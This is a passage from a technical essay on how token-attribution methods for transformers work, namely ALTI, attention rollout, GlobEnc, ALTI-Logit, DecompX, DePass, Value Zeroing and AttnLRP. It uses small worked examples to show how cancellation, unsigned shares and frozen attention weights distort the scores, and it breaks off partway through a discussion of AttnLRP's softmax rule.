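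Ferrando and Voita also present their scores as an alternative to activation patching, which they criticise because its results depend on the text chosen for comparison. Their GPT-2 results support this criticism, since the components that stood out for a prompt about later years depended on which of two contrasting prompts they compared it with. Proximity scores don't need a contrasting text, but they still have a baseline built into the formula, since each score compares y with the sum in which one vector is zero. A zero vector isn't necessarily what the model would produce for an absent or neutral word.

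### When vectors cancel

The assumption about closeness fails most clearly when large vectors cancel each other. Suppose three tokens add 3, −2.5 and 0.5 to a one-dimensional representation with no bias, so the output is 1.

| Vector | Output without it | Fall in length | ALTI share | Norm share | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | −3 |
| −2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.42 | +2.5 |
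| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.5 |

ALTI assigns the entire contribution to the token whose removal changes the output least. The norm shares are proportional to how much removing each token changes the output, but they don't show that two of the tokens pushed the output in opposite directions.

ALTI's calculation is correct here. Removing the 3 changes the output from 1 to −2, which is a large change but makes the output longer. Any score based on the fall in length will miss a change that moves the output past zero to a point at least as far away on the other side.

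In general, a transformed vector's raw ALTI score is its Manhattan length minus twice the total size of the parts that either have the opposite sign to y or overshoot it. A part overshoots y when it has the same sign but is larger, and only the excess counts. If y is 1, the vector 3 overshoots by 2, so its raw score is 3 − 4 = −1.

ALTI and norms therefore agree when every number in every token's vector has the same sign as its counterpart in y and is no larger in magnitude. For example, single-number vectors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 get those same values as shares under either method. With more than one number per vector, the agreement is exact only if the norms are also Manhattan lengths. The bias can break the agreement even when all the tokens' vectors point in the same direction. If a single token adds 3 and the bias is −2, the output is 1, so the token's contribution is larger than the output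 and its raw score is −1.

Cancellation also makes the scores depend on how finely one divides the sum. Suppose the 3 and the −2.5 come from the same token through two different attention heads. ALTI adds up the heads first, so this token's vector is 0.5 and the two tokens get equal scores. Ferrando and Voita score each head separately and then add up the scores, which would give the first token 0 and the other token 1. Both procedures use the same formula on the same run, and neither is obviously right.

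In a real model, these problems should usually be milder than in one dimension. A vector with 768 numbers can cancel against other vectors in some coordinates and reinforce y elsewhere, which makes its score too low but not zero. In BERT, judging by the 18.8% for context, the position's own token usually supplies most of the output, so the vectors from other tokens are less likely to overshoot y.

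Even so, cancellation does occur in practice. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares the direction of each attention or feedforward block's output with the direction of the resulting representation. It treats opposite directions as a sign that the block is erasing something, and measures how much of the model is in effective use by the depth at which the average similarity turns from negative to positive. The comparison covers whole blocks, so it doesn't show how often the vectors of individual tokens cancel. But if an attention block's output points against the representation, at least one of the vectors summed to produce it must too.

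### The case for clipping

Clipping discards all the negative raw scores, but simply keeping them would be worse. In the example, the raw scores of −1, −2.5 and 0.5 add up to −3. Dividing by this total would give shares of 0.33, 0.83 and −0.17, so the only vector that lengthened the output would get the only negative share.

Negative shares would also cause problems when rollout multiplies them across layers. The product of two negative shares is positive, so negative contributions in two successive layers would make a token appear to have supported the result.

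There is also a conceptual argument against clipping, which gives zero to both the token that added 3 and the token that added −2.5. If the question is which tokens produced the output of 1, in Hall's sense of helping to bring it about, zero is reasonable for the token that added −2.5, since it has only a weak claim. Zero is much harder to defend for the token that added 3, because the output would have been negative without it.

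Distance-based scores are most misleading when a word matters because of what it suppresses. Suppose the three vectors come from "good", "not" and some third word, and the classifier treats a higher number as more favourable. Removing "not" would raise the number from 1 to 3.5, yet ALTI gives "not" the same score as a word that added nothing, so a reader of the heat map couldn't tell the two cases apart. In their deletion tests, Ferrando and colleagues found that distance-based scores did considerably better than norms, so the benefit of taking direction into account may outweigh this problem on ordinary text.

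Later methods keep the signs. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) multiply each transformed vector by the model's output weights for a chosen word to find how much the vector directly adds to or subtracts from that word's logit. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, object that reducing a vector to a single score at every layer loses information. They pass the vectors themselves through the layers and the classifier, dividing the biases among the tokens, and get a positive or negative score for each possible label. If the single number in the example were the logit, a signed decomposition would give 3, −2.5 and 0.5, and removing any one vector would lower the logit by exactly that vector's score.

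## From one layer to the prediction

ALTI's shares for a layer describe how the attention block built each new vector from the vectors that entered it. A heat map, however, relates the words of the review to the verdict "negative". To produce a heat map from these shares, ALTI also assumes that contributions multiply from layer to layer and that the make-up of the last representation shows what the prediction is based on.

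### Multiplying shares

A position's share is also the share of the word at that position only in the first layer, because the vectors that enter later layers are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) encountered this problem with raw attention weights in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model's attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, so they didn't indicate which words mattered.

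Their solution, attention rollout, treats the layers as a network of routes. Each weight stands for the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Rollout multiplies the weights along a route and adds up all the routes between a word and the final vector. With made-up shares for two layers, where "marker" is the special token that the classifier uses, the calculation looks like this:

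```
layer 2:  marker = 0.7 marker + 0.3 aches
layer 1:  marker = 0.9 marker + 0.1 aches
          aches  = 0.8 aches  + 0.2 stomach

aches   to final marker:  0.7 x 0.1 + 0.3 x 0.8 = 0.31
stomach to final marker:  0.3 x 0.2             = 0.06
marker  to final marker:  0.7 x 0.9             = 0.63
```

Matrix multiplication does this for all pairs of positions at once. Following each route separately would be impractical, because with 12 layers and 50 tokens there are about 5 billion billion routes from one word to the final marker.

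*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk starts at the final marker and moves down one layer at a time, going to each position with a probability equal to that position's share. A word's score is the probability that the walk ends at that word. The next step from "aches" therefore doesn't depend on how the walk got there. In a real model, the route can matter a lot. The layer above may have used only one aspect of the vector at "aches", and that aspect may have come entirely from "stomach".

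The original version derives its weights from the way a layer adds the output of attention to the old vectors. Abnar and Zuidema write the new vectors as (W + I) times the old ones, where W is the matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, so they divide by 2 to get 0.5W + 0.5I. The derivation leaves out the value matrices, layer normalisation and the feedforward network. It would be exact for a model whose layers only averaged their inputs. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of their "many simplifying assumptions".

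Multiplication is one of these assumptions. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so that the narrowest pipe on a route limits what gets through. They compared each method's scores with how much the model's output changed when they replaced each word with an "unknown" token. At the last layer, the rank correlations were 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. At the third layer, they were 0.70 for flow and 0.51 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was more reliable than rollout.

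Rollout's fixed half is easier to check. It implies that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which would make context 48.6% of the mixture in an average BERT attention block. Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average of 18.8%, with a range of 1.3% to 61.3%. Multiplying the layers together compounds the error. If all 12 layers mixed at the average rate, a walk would have about an 8% chance of never leaving its starting position under the measured figure, but only a 0.03% chance under rollout's.

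*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses the fixed half, applying it to a transformer that classifies images. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also uses rollout, but it uses "influence" and "information flow" to describe only the rollout matrix, not how the model's internal vectors change.

### Measured shares in place of the fixed half

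Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, kept the multiplication and replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors. They also included the second layer normalisation, which comes after the feedforward network. They left out the network itself because its nonlinear function has no exact split into one term per token. To see which parts mattered, they compared several versions with gradient-times-input scores for a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews:

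| Layer scores, combined by rollout | Rank correlation with gradient times input |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half for the residual | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half for the residual | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 |
| As above, plus the first layer normalisation | −0.21 |
| As above, plus both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

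Measuring the residual connection helped with both kinds of score. The second-to-last row is odd because including one more real component of the model turned a strong positive correlation into a negative one. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the two normalisations help only as a pair. But adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference in Ferrando and colleagues' deletion tests. The product of 12 matrices is evidently sensitive to how one scores a single layer. The correlations also compare one attribution method with another, so a value of 0.77 shows that the two methods agree, but not that either predicts the effect of removing a word.

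ALTI uses its proximity shares in the same way. If C¹ is the matrix of shares for the first layer and Cᴸ the matrix for the last, the final scores are the product Cᴸ · … · C¹. Each share already includes the residual connection, so ALTI doesn't need the fixed half. The user reads the scores for a review from the row for the special marker, and the scores for a masked-word prediction from the row for the mask.

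In their later paper on ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and colleagues state that this product assumes each representation is a linear combination of the representations one layer down, with a single number per token and numbers that add up to 1. Transformers violate this assumption because they multiply each token's vector by whole matrices before adding it. A matrix can reverse some parts of a vector, enlarge others and erase the rest. Multiplying the matrices themselves would keep track of these changes, but a single share per token records only how much of that token arrived.

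*LIG* (2026) tests the multiplication directly within a single layer. It uses integrated gradients to score the attention and feedforward steps separately, multiplies the two sets of scores, and compares the product with a score for the whole layer.

### When two routes cancel

Suppose an input a reaches the output by two routes, one of which reverses its sign:

```
p      =  a + e  =   1 + 1  =  2
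q      = -a + g  =  -1 + 3  =  2
output =  p + q  =   2 + 2  =  4
```

ALTI's shares of p are 0.5 for a and 0.5 for e. In q, the −1 from a points away from the result, so ALTI clips its share to 0 and g gets 1. The output is half p and half q. Multiplying gives these scores:

| Input | ALTI score | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0 |
| e | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1 |
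| g | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −3 |

Removing a lowers p to 1 and raises q to 3, so the output stays at 4. The a terms cancel and the output is e + g, so the correct shares for a, e and g would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75. ALTI instead assigns 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a the same score as e even though removing e lowers the output and removing a does not.

The root of the problem is the loss of signs, not clipping itself. Shares proportional to length would give *a* an even higher score, 0.375, because they would count its −1 in *q* as positive. If no share is negative, another route can never lower a word's score, and the score is zero only if every route contains a zero. The total effect is what remains after positive and negative routes offset each other, so it can't be calculated from shares without signs.

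Signed fractions would work in this example. Input a makes up 1/2 of p and −1/2 of q, so its total is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But if g were 1, q would be zero, and a fraction of zero is undefined. Real representations also have hundreds of numbers, so a word would have a different fraction for each.

The 0.25 has some basis, since a helped to produce p and p helped to produce the output. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that a contributed to the output, just as it is a mistake to blame Suzy's broken wrist for the publication of her paper.

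Routes with opposite signs also occur in trained models. Given "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Evelyn". Earlier researchers had found one group of attention heads that raises the logit of the correct name and another that lowers it. Ferrando and colleagues used signed scores to confirm that both groups rely on the same earlier mention of that name. A product of unsigned shares could credit the name for both routes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar opposition on a larger scale in recent models, between components called readers and others called brakes.

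Unsigned scores can also mislead when no word's own contributions cancel out. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, which begins "the article on" and ends with "large systems", the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout gave high weights to both "article" and "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction, so the model depended on that word. The plural noun "systems" may well have pushed the model towards the wrong verb, but its weight doesn't show whether it helped or hurt.

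### What the classifier reads

Even perfect shares of the last representation would not be shares of the prediction, because ALTI leaves out the classifier and so can't explain each output separately, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section. The following case is a simpler version of the one with "aches" and "nachos". Two tokens, a and b, contribute to the last representation, and the logit is its first number:

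```
T_a    = (0, 4)
T_b    = (1, 0)
----------------
total  = (1, 4)      logit = 1
```

Removing a shortens the total by 4 and removing b shortens it by 1, so ALTI's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, while the contributions to the logit are 0 and 1. If we replace the classifier with one that uses the second number, the logit becomes 4, all of it from a. The ALTI shares are still 0.8 and 0.2, as they would be for any classifier.

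In practice the mismatch may be smaller. When developers fine-tune BERT to tell good reviews from bad ones, training should fill the marker's final vector with whatever the classifier needs. It is then reasonable to guess that a word that makes up much of this vector matters to the prediction. This may partly explain why ALTI did well in the deletion tests in its paper, most of which were on sentiment.

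The guess is less reliable when there are more than two labels. Modarressi and colleagues give an example in which BERT classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT predicted that the sentence followed, and both ALTI and GlobEnc highlighted "or bolted". DecompX, which calculates a score for each label, linked these words to "contradiction" and hardly at all to the label that BERT predicted.

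A model that predicts the next word computes a logit for every word in the vocabulary from the same final vector, and no single set of shares can be right for all of them. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows attention rollout scores for "The capital of France is". Rollout gives 0.35 to the start marker and 0.13 to each of the five words, both for the answer "Paris" and for the answer "known".

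### ALTI-Logit

To calculate scores for a particular output, researchers can split its logit into parts. In most newer models, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all the attention and feedforward blocks. A logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in this vector after a last normalisation. Dividing each part by the normalisation scale from the original run therefore gives one signed amount per block. When *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applied this method to a Qwen model and to SmolLM3, the parts added up to the model's actual preference for one answer to within 0.05 logits on average.

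ALTI-Logit, from the 2023 paper by Ferrando and colleagues, extends this from blocks to input words:

1. At each layer, split the attention block's output at the last position into one transformed vector per position.
2. Multiply each transformed vector by the output weights of the chosen word. This gives the number of logits that each position added or subtracted.
3. Use ALTI's product for the layers below to divide each of these numbers among the input words.
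4. Add up the results over all layers.

In the paper's illustration, the next word is "time", and two positions add 10 and 4 logits to it. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it gets credit for 5 + 1 = 6 of those logits.

Steps 1 and 2 solve the problem with the classifier. In the case with T_a and T_b, ALTI-Logit gives the correct values, 0 and 1. The two steps also make it possible to ask contrastive questions, such as why the model wrote "has" and not "have", by subtracting the scores for one word from the scores for the other.

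Step 3 still uses unsigned shares. Suppose that p and q from the cancellation example are vectors at two earlier positions, and that the last layer adds them to get the logit. Each then contributes 2 to the logit. ALTI-Logit divides the 2 from p equally between a and e, and gives all of the 2 from q to g. The scores for a, e and g are therefore 1, 1 and 2. They add up to the logit of 4, as they should, but a still gets 1 even though removing it would change nothing.

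Ferrando and colleagues also tested a simpler version that skips step 3 and credits the word at each position with whatever that position adds. They used sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the next word, and checked how highly each method ranked the word that the rule depends on. The two versions did about equally well overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when that word was far from the prediction, especially for verbs far from their subjects. The product of shares therefore seems to help over longer distances, even though it can't handle cancellation.

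ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the outputs of the feedforward blocks among the words. As Arras and colleagues point out, its word scores add up to the logit only when combined with a separate term for each feedforward block at the last position. One reason to leave these outputs undivided is that feedforward blocks don't move anything between positions. But the vector each block receives is already a mixture of many words, and the block's output depends nonlinearly on that mixture.

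Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and otherwise outputs 0. If two words each add 1 to its input, it outputs 1. Either word alone would have produced 0, so removing either one reduces the output by 1. The two effects add up to 2, but the output to be divided between the words is only 1.

Leaving the amount undivided is honest, but it can hide a word's effect on the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues found a feedforward neuron in a late layer of GPT-2 that raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". ALTI-Logit records this effect under the feedforward block, though most people would attribute it to the word "this".

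These amounts can be important. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the last few layers, attention pushed the prediction away from the forbidden word, while the feedforward blocks pushed it towards that word at every late layer, most strongly near the end. Word scores covering only attention would miss the feedforward blocks' effect in such a model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the last feedforward blocks favour whichever label appears most often in the prompt, so they too depend on its words.

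Ferrando and colleagues recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool to use alongside other methods, and advise against treating it as a definitive explanation.

### Vectors instead of shares

DecompX tracks each word's part of every vector through the layers instead of multiplying shares. At the start, the vector at each position belongs entirely to the word there. Each attention block then applies its value matrices and attention weights to every word's part separately and, at each position, adds up the parts that belong to the same word. After the last layer, the classifier turns each word's part of the marker's vector into a signed score for each label.

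In the cancellation example, a arrives once as +1 and once as −1, and the two add up to 0. All the methods can now be compared on both cases:

| Method | a, e, g (first case) | a, b (second case) |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| ALTI-Logit | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| DecompX | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Fall in output if removed | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1 |

DecompX gets both cases exactly right because they consist only of addition and sign changes. Like the other methods, it treats the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation as fixed at their values from the original run. It also needs rules for feedforward blocks and biases.

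A feedforward neuron passes its input through an activation function. A simple one, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and BERT uses a smoother variant. DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. If the input was 4 and the output 2, the slope is 0.5, and DecompX multiplies each word's part of the input by 0.5. The parts then add up to the true output. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex rule, with a different slope for each word's part, might be more accurate. They chose a single slope for efficiency and to keep the sum correct.

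Biases are numbers that the model adds whatever the input, so they don't belong to any word, but without them the scores would not add up to the logit. DecompX therefore divides each bias among the words, giving more to words whose vectors are long and lie along the same line as the bias. As a result, a word's score can differ from the effect of removing it. In the earlier example of a single token that adds 3 and a bias of −2, DecompX gives the token a score of 1, although removing it while keeping the bias would lower the output by 3.

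Modarressi and colleagues found that biases had only a slight effect on their masking tests. In one example, including the biases left the ranking of the words unchanged but shifted the zero point, which determines whether a word counts as supporting or opposing the label. The sign of a score close to zero may therefore depend on how DecompX divides the biases.

They also tested which repairs mattered most by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.307 for GlobEnc, 0.326 for GlobEnc with feedforward blocks, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.627 for DecompX. Leaving the classifier out of DecompX weakened its results more than leaving out the feedforward blocks or the biases. Even without feedforward blocks and biases, carrying vectors through the layers did better than GlobEnc's rollout. Both premises therefore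 seem to reduce accuracy in practice, and the one about the last representation matters more than its place in a limitations section might suggest.

### DePass and the feedforward problem

DePass applies much the same idea to models that generate text, including Llama and Qwen. It also carries one vector per input word through the network, with attention weights and neuron activations fixed, and its scores add up to the logit. It differs mainly in the feedforward blocks. There, DePass calculates how much each word's vector adds to a neuron's input, then divides the neuron's output among the words with a softmax, the function that also scales attention weights.

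A softmax never gives a negative share, even to a word that lowers a neuron's input. Suppose one word adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −2. The input and output are then both 1.

| Part of the input | DecompX score | DePass score | Change in the neuron's output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.99 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.01 | +2 |

Each method correctly predicts the effect of removing one of the two words. Removing the first word would lower the output by about 1, as DePass implies, because a ReLU's output can't fall below zero. DecompX implies a fall of 3. Removing the second word would raise the output by 2, as DecompX implies, but DePass gives that word a very small positive score. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so their sums can't be used to choose between the methods.

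Both methods fail when the second word's negative part outweighs the first word's positive part. If the parts are 1 and −2, the neuron's input is −1 and its output is 0. That leaves nothing to divide, so both words get a score of 0 from this neuron, even though removing the second word would raise the output to 1. With BERT's smoother function, DecompX would give the second word a negative score, but one much smaller in size than the word's effect. A word such as "not" could work this way, by preventing a neuron from responding to "good".

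Hong and colleagues say the softmax rule began as a heuristic, and they defend it by its results. They tested it against two linear rules on a Llama 2 model, using factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". When they masked the 10% of tokens that each rule scored highest, the probability of the right answer changed by an average of 80.8% with the softmax rule and by 64.8% and 59.4% with the linear ones. The toy neuron suggests that the softmax rule may have done better because masking the top tokens removes supporters, where that rule is stronger, and doesn't test whether a method can recognise an opponent.

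The softmax also gives a positive share to a word that adds nothing to a neuron's input, so the scores depend on how many pieces the text is split into. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the model splits the first word into "Catal" and "onia", which score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When Hong and colleagues treated the word as one piece from the start, it scored 6.38.

Even an accurate split of a logit isn't quite a split of the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Hong and colleagues give DePass scores for "The capital of France is" with two possible next words, and subtracting one set from the other gives the last column:

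| Token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

For "Paris", "capital" scores much higher than "France", but "capital" also adds most of that amount to "known". The logit for "Paris" is 4.50 higher than the logit for "known", which makes "Paris" about 90 times as likely, and "France" contributes more to this difference than "capital" does. The lead of "France" over "capital" would probably be larger if "Paris" were compared with "Berlin", since "capital" should favour both cities.

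## What the scores hold fixed

Many of the scores from ALTI, ALTI-Logit, DecompX and DePass differ, but all four methods take the attention weights and the normalisation factor from the original run and treat them as constants. For a review of 50 tokens, BERT computes 360,000 attention weights, one for each pair of tokens in each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers. All of these weights depend on the words of the review, but a method that freezes them computes its scores as if they didn't.

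Arras and colleagues compare three decompositions. Only AttnLRP assigns some of the credit to the attention weights, and even it holds the normalisation factor fixed. A token can affect the output through its key or query, by changing how much weight other tokens' values receive. A score that holds the attention weights fixed omits this effect.

### A token with an empty value

Take a single attention head that reads three tokens, and let the logit be the first number of its output:

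```
token   weight   value     weight x value
a       0.25     (4, 0)    (1, 0)
b       0.25     (0, 4)    (0, 1)
c       0.50     (0, 0)    (0, 0)
-----------------------------------------
output                     (1, 1)     logit = 1
```

Token c receives half of the attention but adds nothing. ALTI assigns shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to tokens a, b and c. DecompX, which tracks the logit, would assign 1, 0 and 0. Setting c's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero.

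Deleting c raises the logit from 1 to 2. The softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again, so a and b now get 0.5 each and the output becomes (2, 2).

| Token | ALTI share | Change in logit if value set to zero | Change in logit if token deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | +0.33 |
| c | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Deleting c moves the logit as far as deleting a does, but in the opposite direction. Even deleting b has a small effect of this kind, because b also takes up weight that a would otherwise get.

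Tokens like c are common. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) describe GPT-2's start-of-text marker as an "attention sink", because it receives a lot of attention but its value adds almost nothing. Ferrando and Voita found that the first full stop in a text usually comes to play the same role in Llama 2, even when it only marks an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

A token with an empty value can still have a causal effect, though Chen and colleagues may be right that the start marker is causally inert. In the example, c halves everything the head passes on. If the model normalised this output immediately, the halving would disappear, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction. In a real layer, the residual connection adds the old vector before normalisation, so c would reduce the head's influence relative to what was already there.

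Freezing the normalisation factor can hide a token's effect in the same way. Suppose a representation is (3, 4), the 4 comes entirely from token d, and the model divides the vector by its length, which is 5. (Llama's normalisation does this, apart from a constant factor.) The result is (0.6, 0.8), so a logit equal to the first number is 0.6. If someone removes d and keeps dividing by 5, the logit stays at 0.6, so d's frozen score is zero. If the model instead recomputes the length after d is removed, it divides by 3 and the logit rises to 1.

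### Looking up the right letter

Frozen scores leave out more when the model has to look something up. Given the prompt "river: M, hill: K, river:", for example, the model should continue with "M". At the last position, the query carries information from the second "river" and matches the key of the letter after the first "river". If the attention weights are 0.9 on "M" and 0.1 on "K", and each letter's value adds 10 to its own logit at full weight, the logits are 9 for "M" and 1 for "K", a lead of 8.

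A signed decomposition with frozen attention splits this lead into 9 for the token "M" and −1 for the token "K". Both occurrences of "river" score zero for this head. But changing the last word from "river" to "hill" would swap the attention weights and make the lead −8, so the answer depends on a word that scored zero.

ALTI probably wouldn't give "river" a share of exactly zero, because earlier layers mix it into the vectors at later positions. The vector for "M" must contain some trace of "river", or its key could not match. But the share would measure how much of "river" was mixed in, which could be tiny even though the match depends on that trace.

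The frozen score correctly identifies the token "M" as the source of the letter in the output, which is enough for someone who only wants to know where the letter was copied from. It doesn't show why the model copied "M" and not "K".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The group's earlier attribution graphs trace how interpretable features inside a model influence each other with attention held fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the output, which amounts to saying that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues consider this explanation useless.

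They therefore split the attention scores themselves, the numbers that go into the softmax. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. The largest terms showed that the relevant heads favour names, especially the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, they removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only from the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Those heads could still copy the same value from "Sally", but Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This intervention on the keys confirms that the "river" case occurs in a real model.

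The effect of altering heads also depended on what else stayed fixed. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many to get the same result. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

Kamath and colleagues' method still doesn't cover token c. It explains a position's score, but the weight also depends on the scores of the competing positions. Token c lowers a's weight without changing a's score. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find such effects, although the scores at the other positions can be inspected by hand.

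### The case for freezing attention

The main argument for freezing, despite these examples, is that deleting a token changes the computation being studied. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that changing a token's input vector also changes its query and key, and therefore the attention weights. The new run then shows how the model mixes the tokens of a different text.

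This is a good argument if the question is how the model built its actual representation. Deleting c gives the head weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which it never had in the original run, and the whole rise in the logit comes from a's larger contribution. If the scores must add up to the logit of 1 and c gets −1 for lowering it, a and b must get a total of 2, although together they added only 1.

The same paper proposes Value Zeroing, which removes a token's content but leaves the attention weights alone. For each layer, it works as follows:

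1. Set one token's value to zero in every head. Keep its query and key, and all the attention weights.
2. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, both normalisations and the feedforward network.
3. At each position, measure the cosine distance between the new output vector and the original one. (Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores length.)
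4. Repeat for every token, then scale the distances at each position so that they add up to 1.

Value Zeroing is a full intervention, because it changes something inside the model and reruns the calculation that follows. It also holds less fixed than ALTI does, since the normalisation factors and the feedforward network can change. But it measures only the angle by which one layer's output turns, which has no sign and no connection to any particular prediction.

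In the three-token example, if we ignore the rest of the layer, zeroing the value of a or b turns the output by 45 degrees. Both get a score of 0.5 and c gets zero, the same scores as ALTI gives, although the logit depends only on what a supplies. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combines the layers by rollout to score input words for the whole model, and this brings back the problems with multiplying shares.

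The paper tested single layers on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb masked. The word "pictures" determines that the verb should be "do", so it should affect the representation at the mask. Value Zeroing gave such words higher scores than the other context-mixing methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Including the feedforward network was worthwhile, because scores that covered only the attention block made it look as if BERT hardly used these words. But the task suits the method, because the information that "pictures" is plural has to reach the verb. A test in which the key word only selects what to copy could well give different results.

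Ferrando and Voita give a different defense of reading a single run. Their method, information flow routes, starts at the final representation and computes a proximity score for every vector that a head, a feedforward block or the residual connection added to it. It keeps the vectors that score above a threshold, such as 0.04, moves down to the positions they came from, and repeats until it reaches the input. They treat the attention weights as "prediction-specific constants", so they can build the whole graph from one forward pass. On 50 prompts, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on activation patching.

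Besides being slow, patching finds only what differs between the two prompts it compares. Ferrando and Voita found that GPT-2's routes for prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, but also included several heads that were active on almost every prompt. Those heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita compared these routes with routes for prompts containing three different names, and patching had missed them for the same reason: a component that does the same thing in both prompts doesn't contribute to the difference between them.

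This is an advantage for someone who wants a list of everything that took part in producing an output, but it doesn't help with token c. A vector of zeros has a proximity score of zero, so no route can pass through c.

Another reason to freeze is mathematical, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) set it out in *XAI for Transformers*. They want the scores to add up to the output, and gradient times input fails to do this in transformers. Normalisation is the simplest case. Stretching a vector by 1% leaves its normalised version the same, so the output doesn't respond to the stretch. The scores for the vector's numbers add up to that response, so their sum is zero (or very nearly, because models include a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the scores for the normalisation step's output added up to a logit of 5, the scores for its input would add up to roughly 0.

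Attention causes a milder version of the same problem. Ali and colleagues show that the total changes whenever a head's attention weights vary together with the vectors it mixes, which is likely, since the model computes the weights from those same vectors. Treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants makes both steps linear, so they preserve the total. In code, this takes only a few commands to stop the gradient at those points.

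### Giving the attention weights a share

The result is LRP with frozen attention, which later papers call CP-LRP. It passes a head's share of the logit back to the tokens in proportion to their weighted values, so a, b and c get 1, 0 and 0. Ali and colleagues note that the query gets nothing under this rule. In the lookup example, the second "river" therefore gets nothing.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, accept that the earlier rule improved the scores considerably, but object that it avoids the nonlinear part of attention. Their method divides the credit, which they call relevance, like this:

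1. For each product of an attention weight and a value, give half of the relevance to the weight and half to the value.
2. Pass the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores, using the formula below.
3. Give half of each score's relevance to the query and half to the key.

```
relevance of score i  =  z_i (R_i - A_i x R_total)

z_i      = attention score of token i, before the softmax
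A_i      = attention weight of token i
R_i      = relevance of that weight
R_total  = relevance of all the weights together
```

Arras and colleagues prove that step 2 equals gradient times input for the softmax. This step can give a token with an empty value a nonzero score. In the three-token example, a's value and a's weight each get 0.5, and the weights of b and c get 0. The relevance of c's attention score, z_c, is then z_c × (0 − 0.5 × 0.5) = −0.25 z_c.

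If the attention scores are 0, 0 and 0.69, c gets −0.17. The sign is right, because c does hold the logit down. However, a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all three leaves the weights as they were. The relevance changes anyway:

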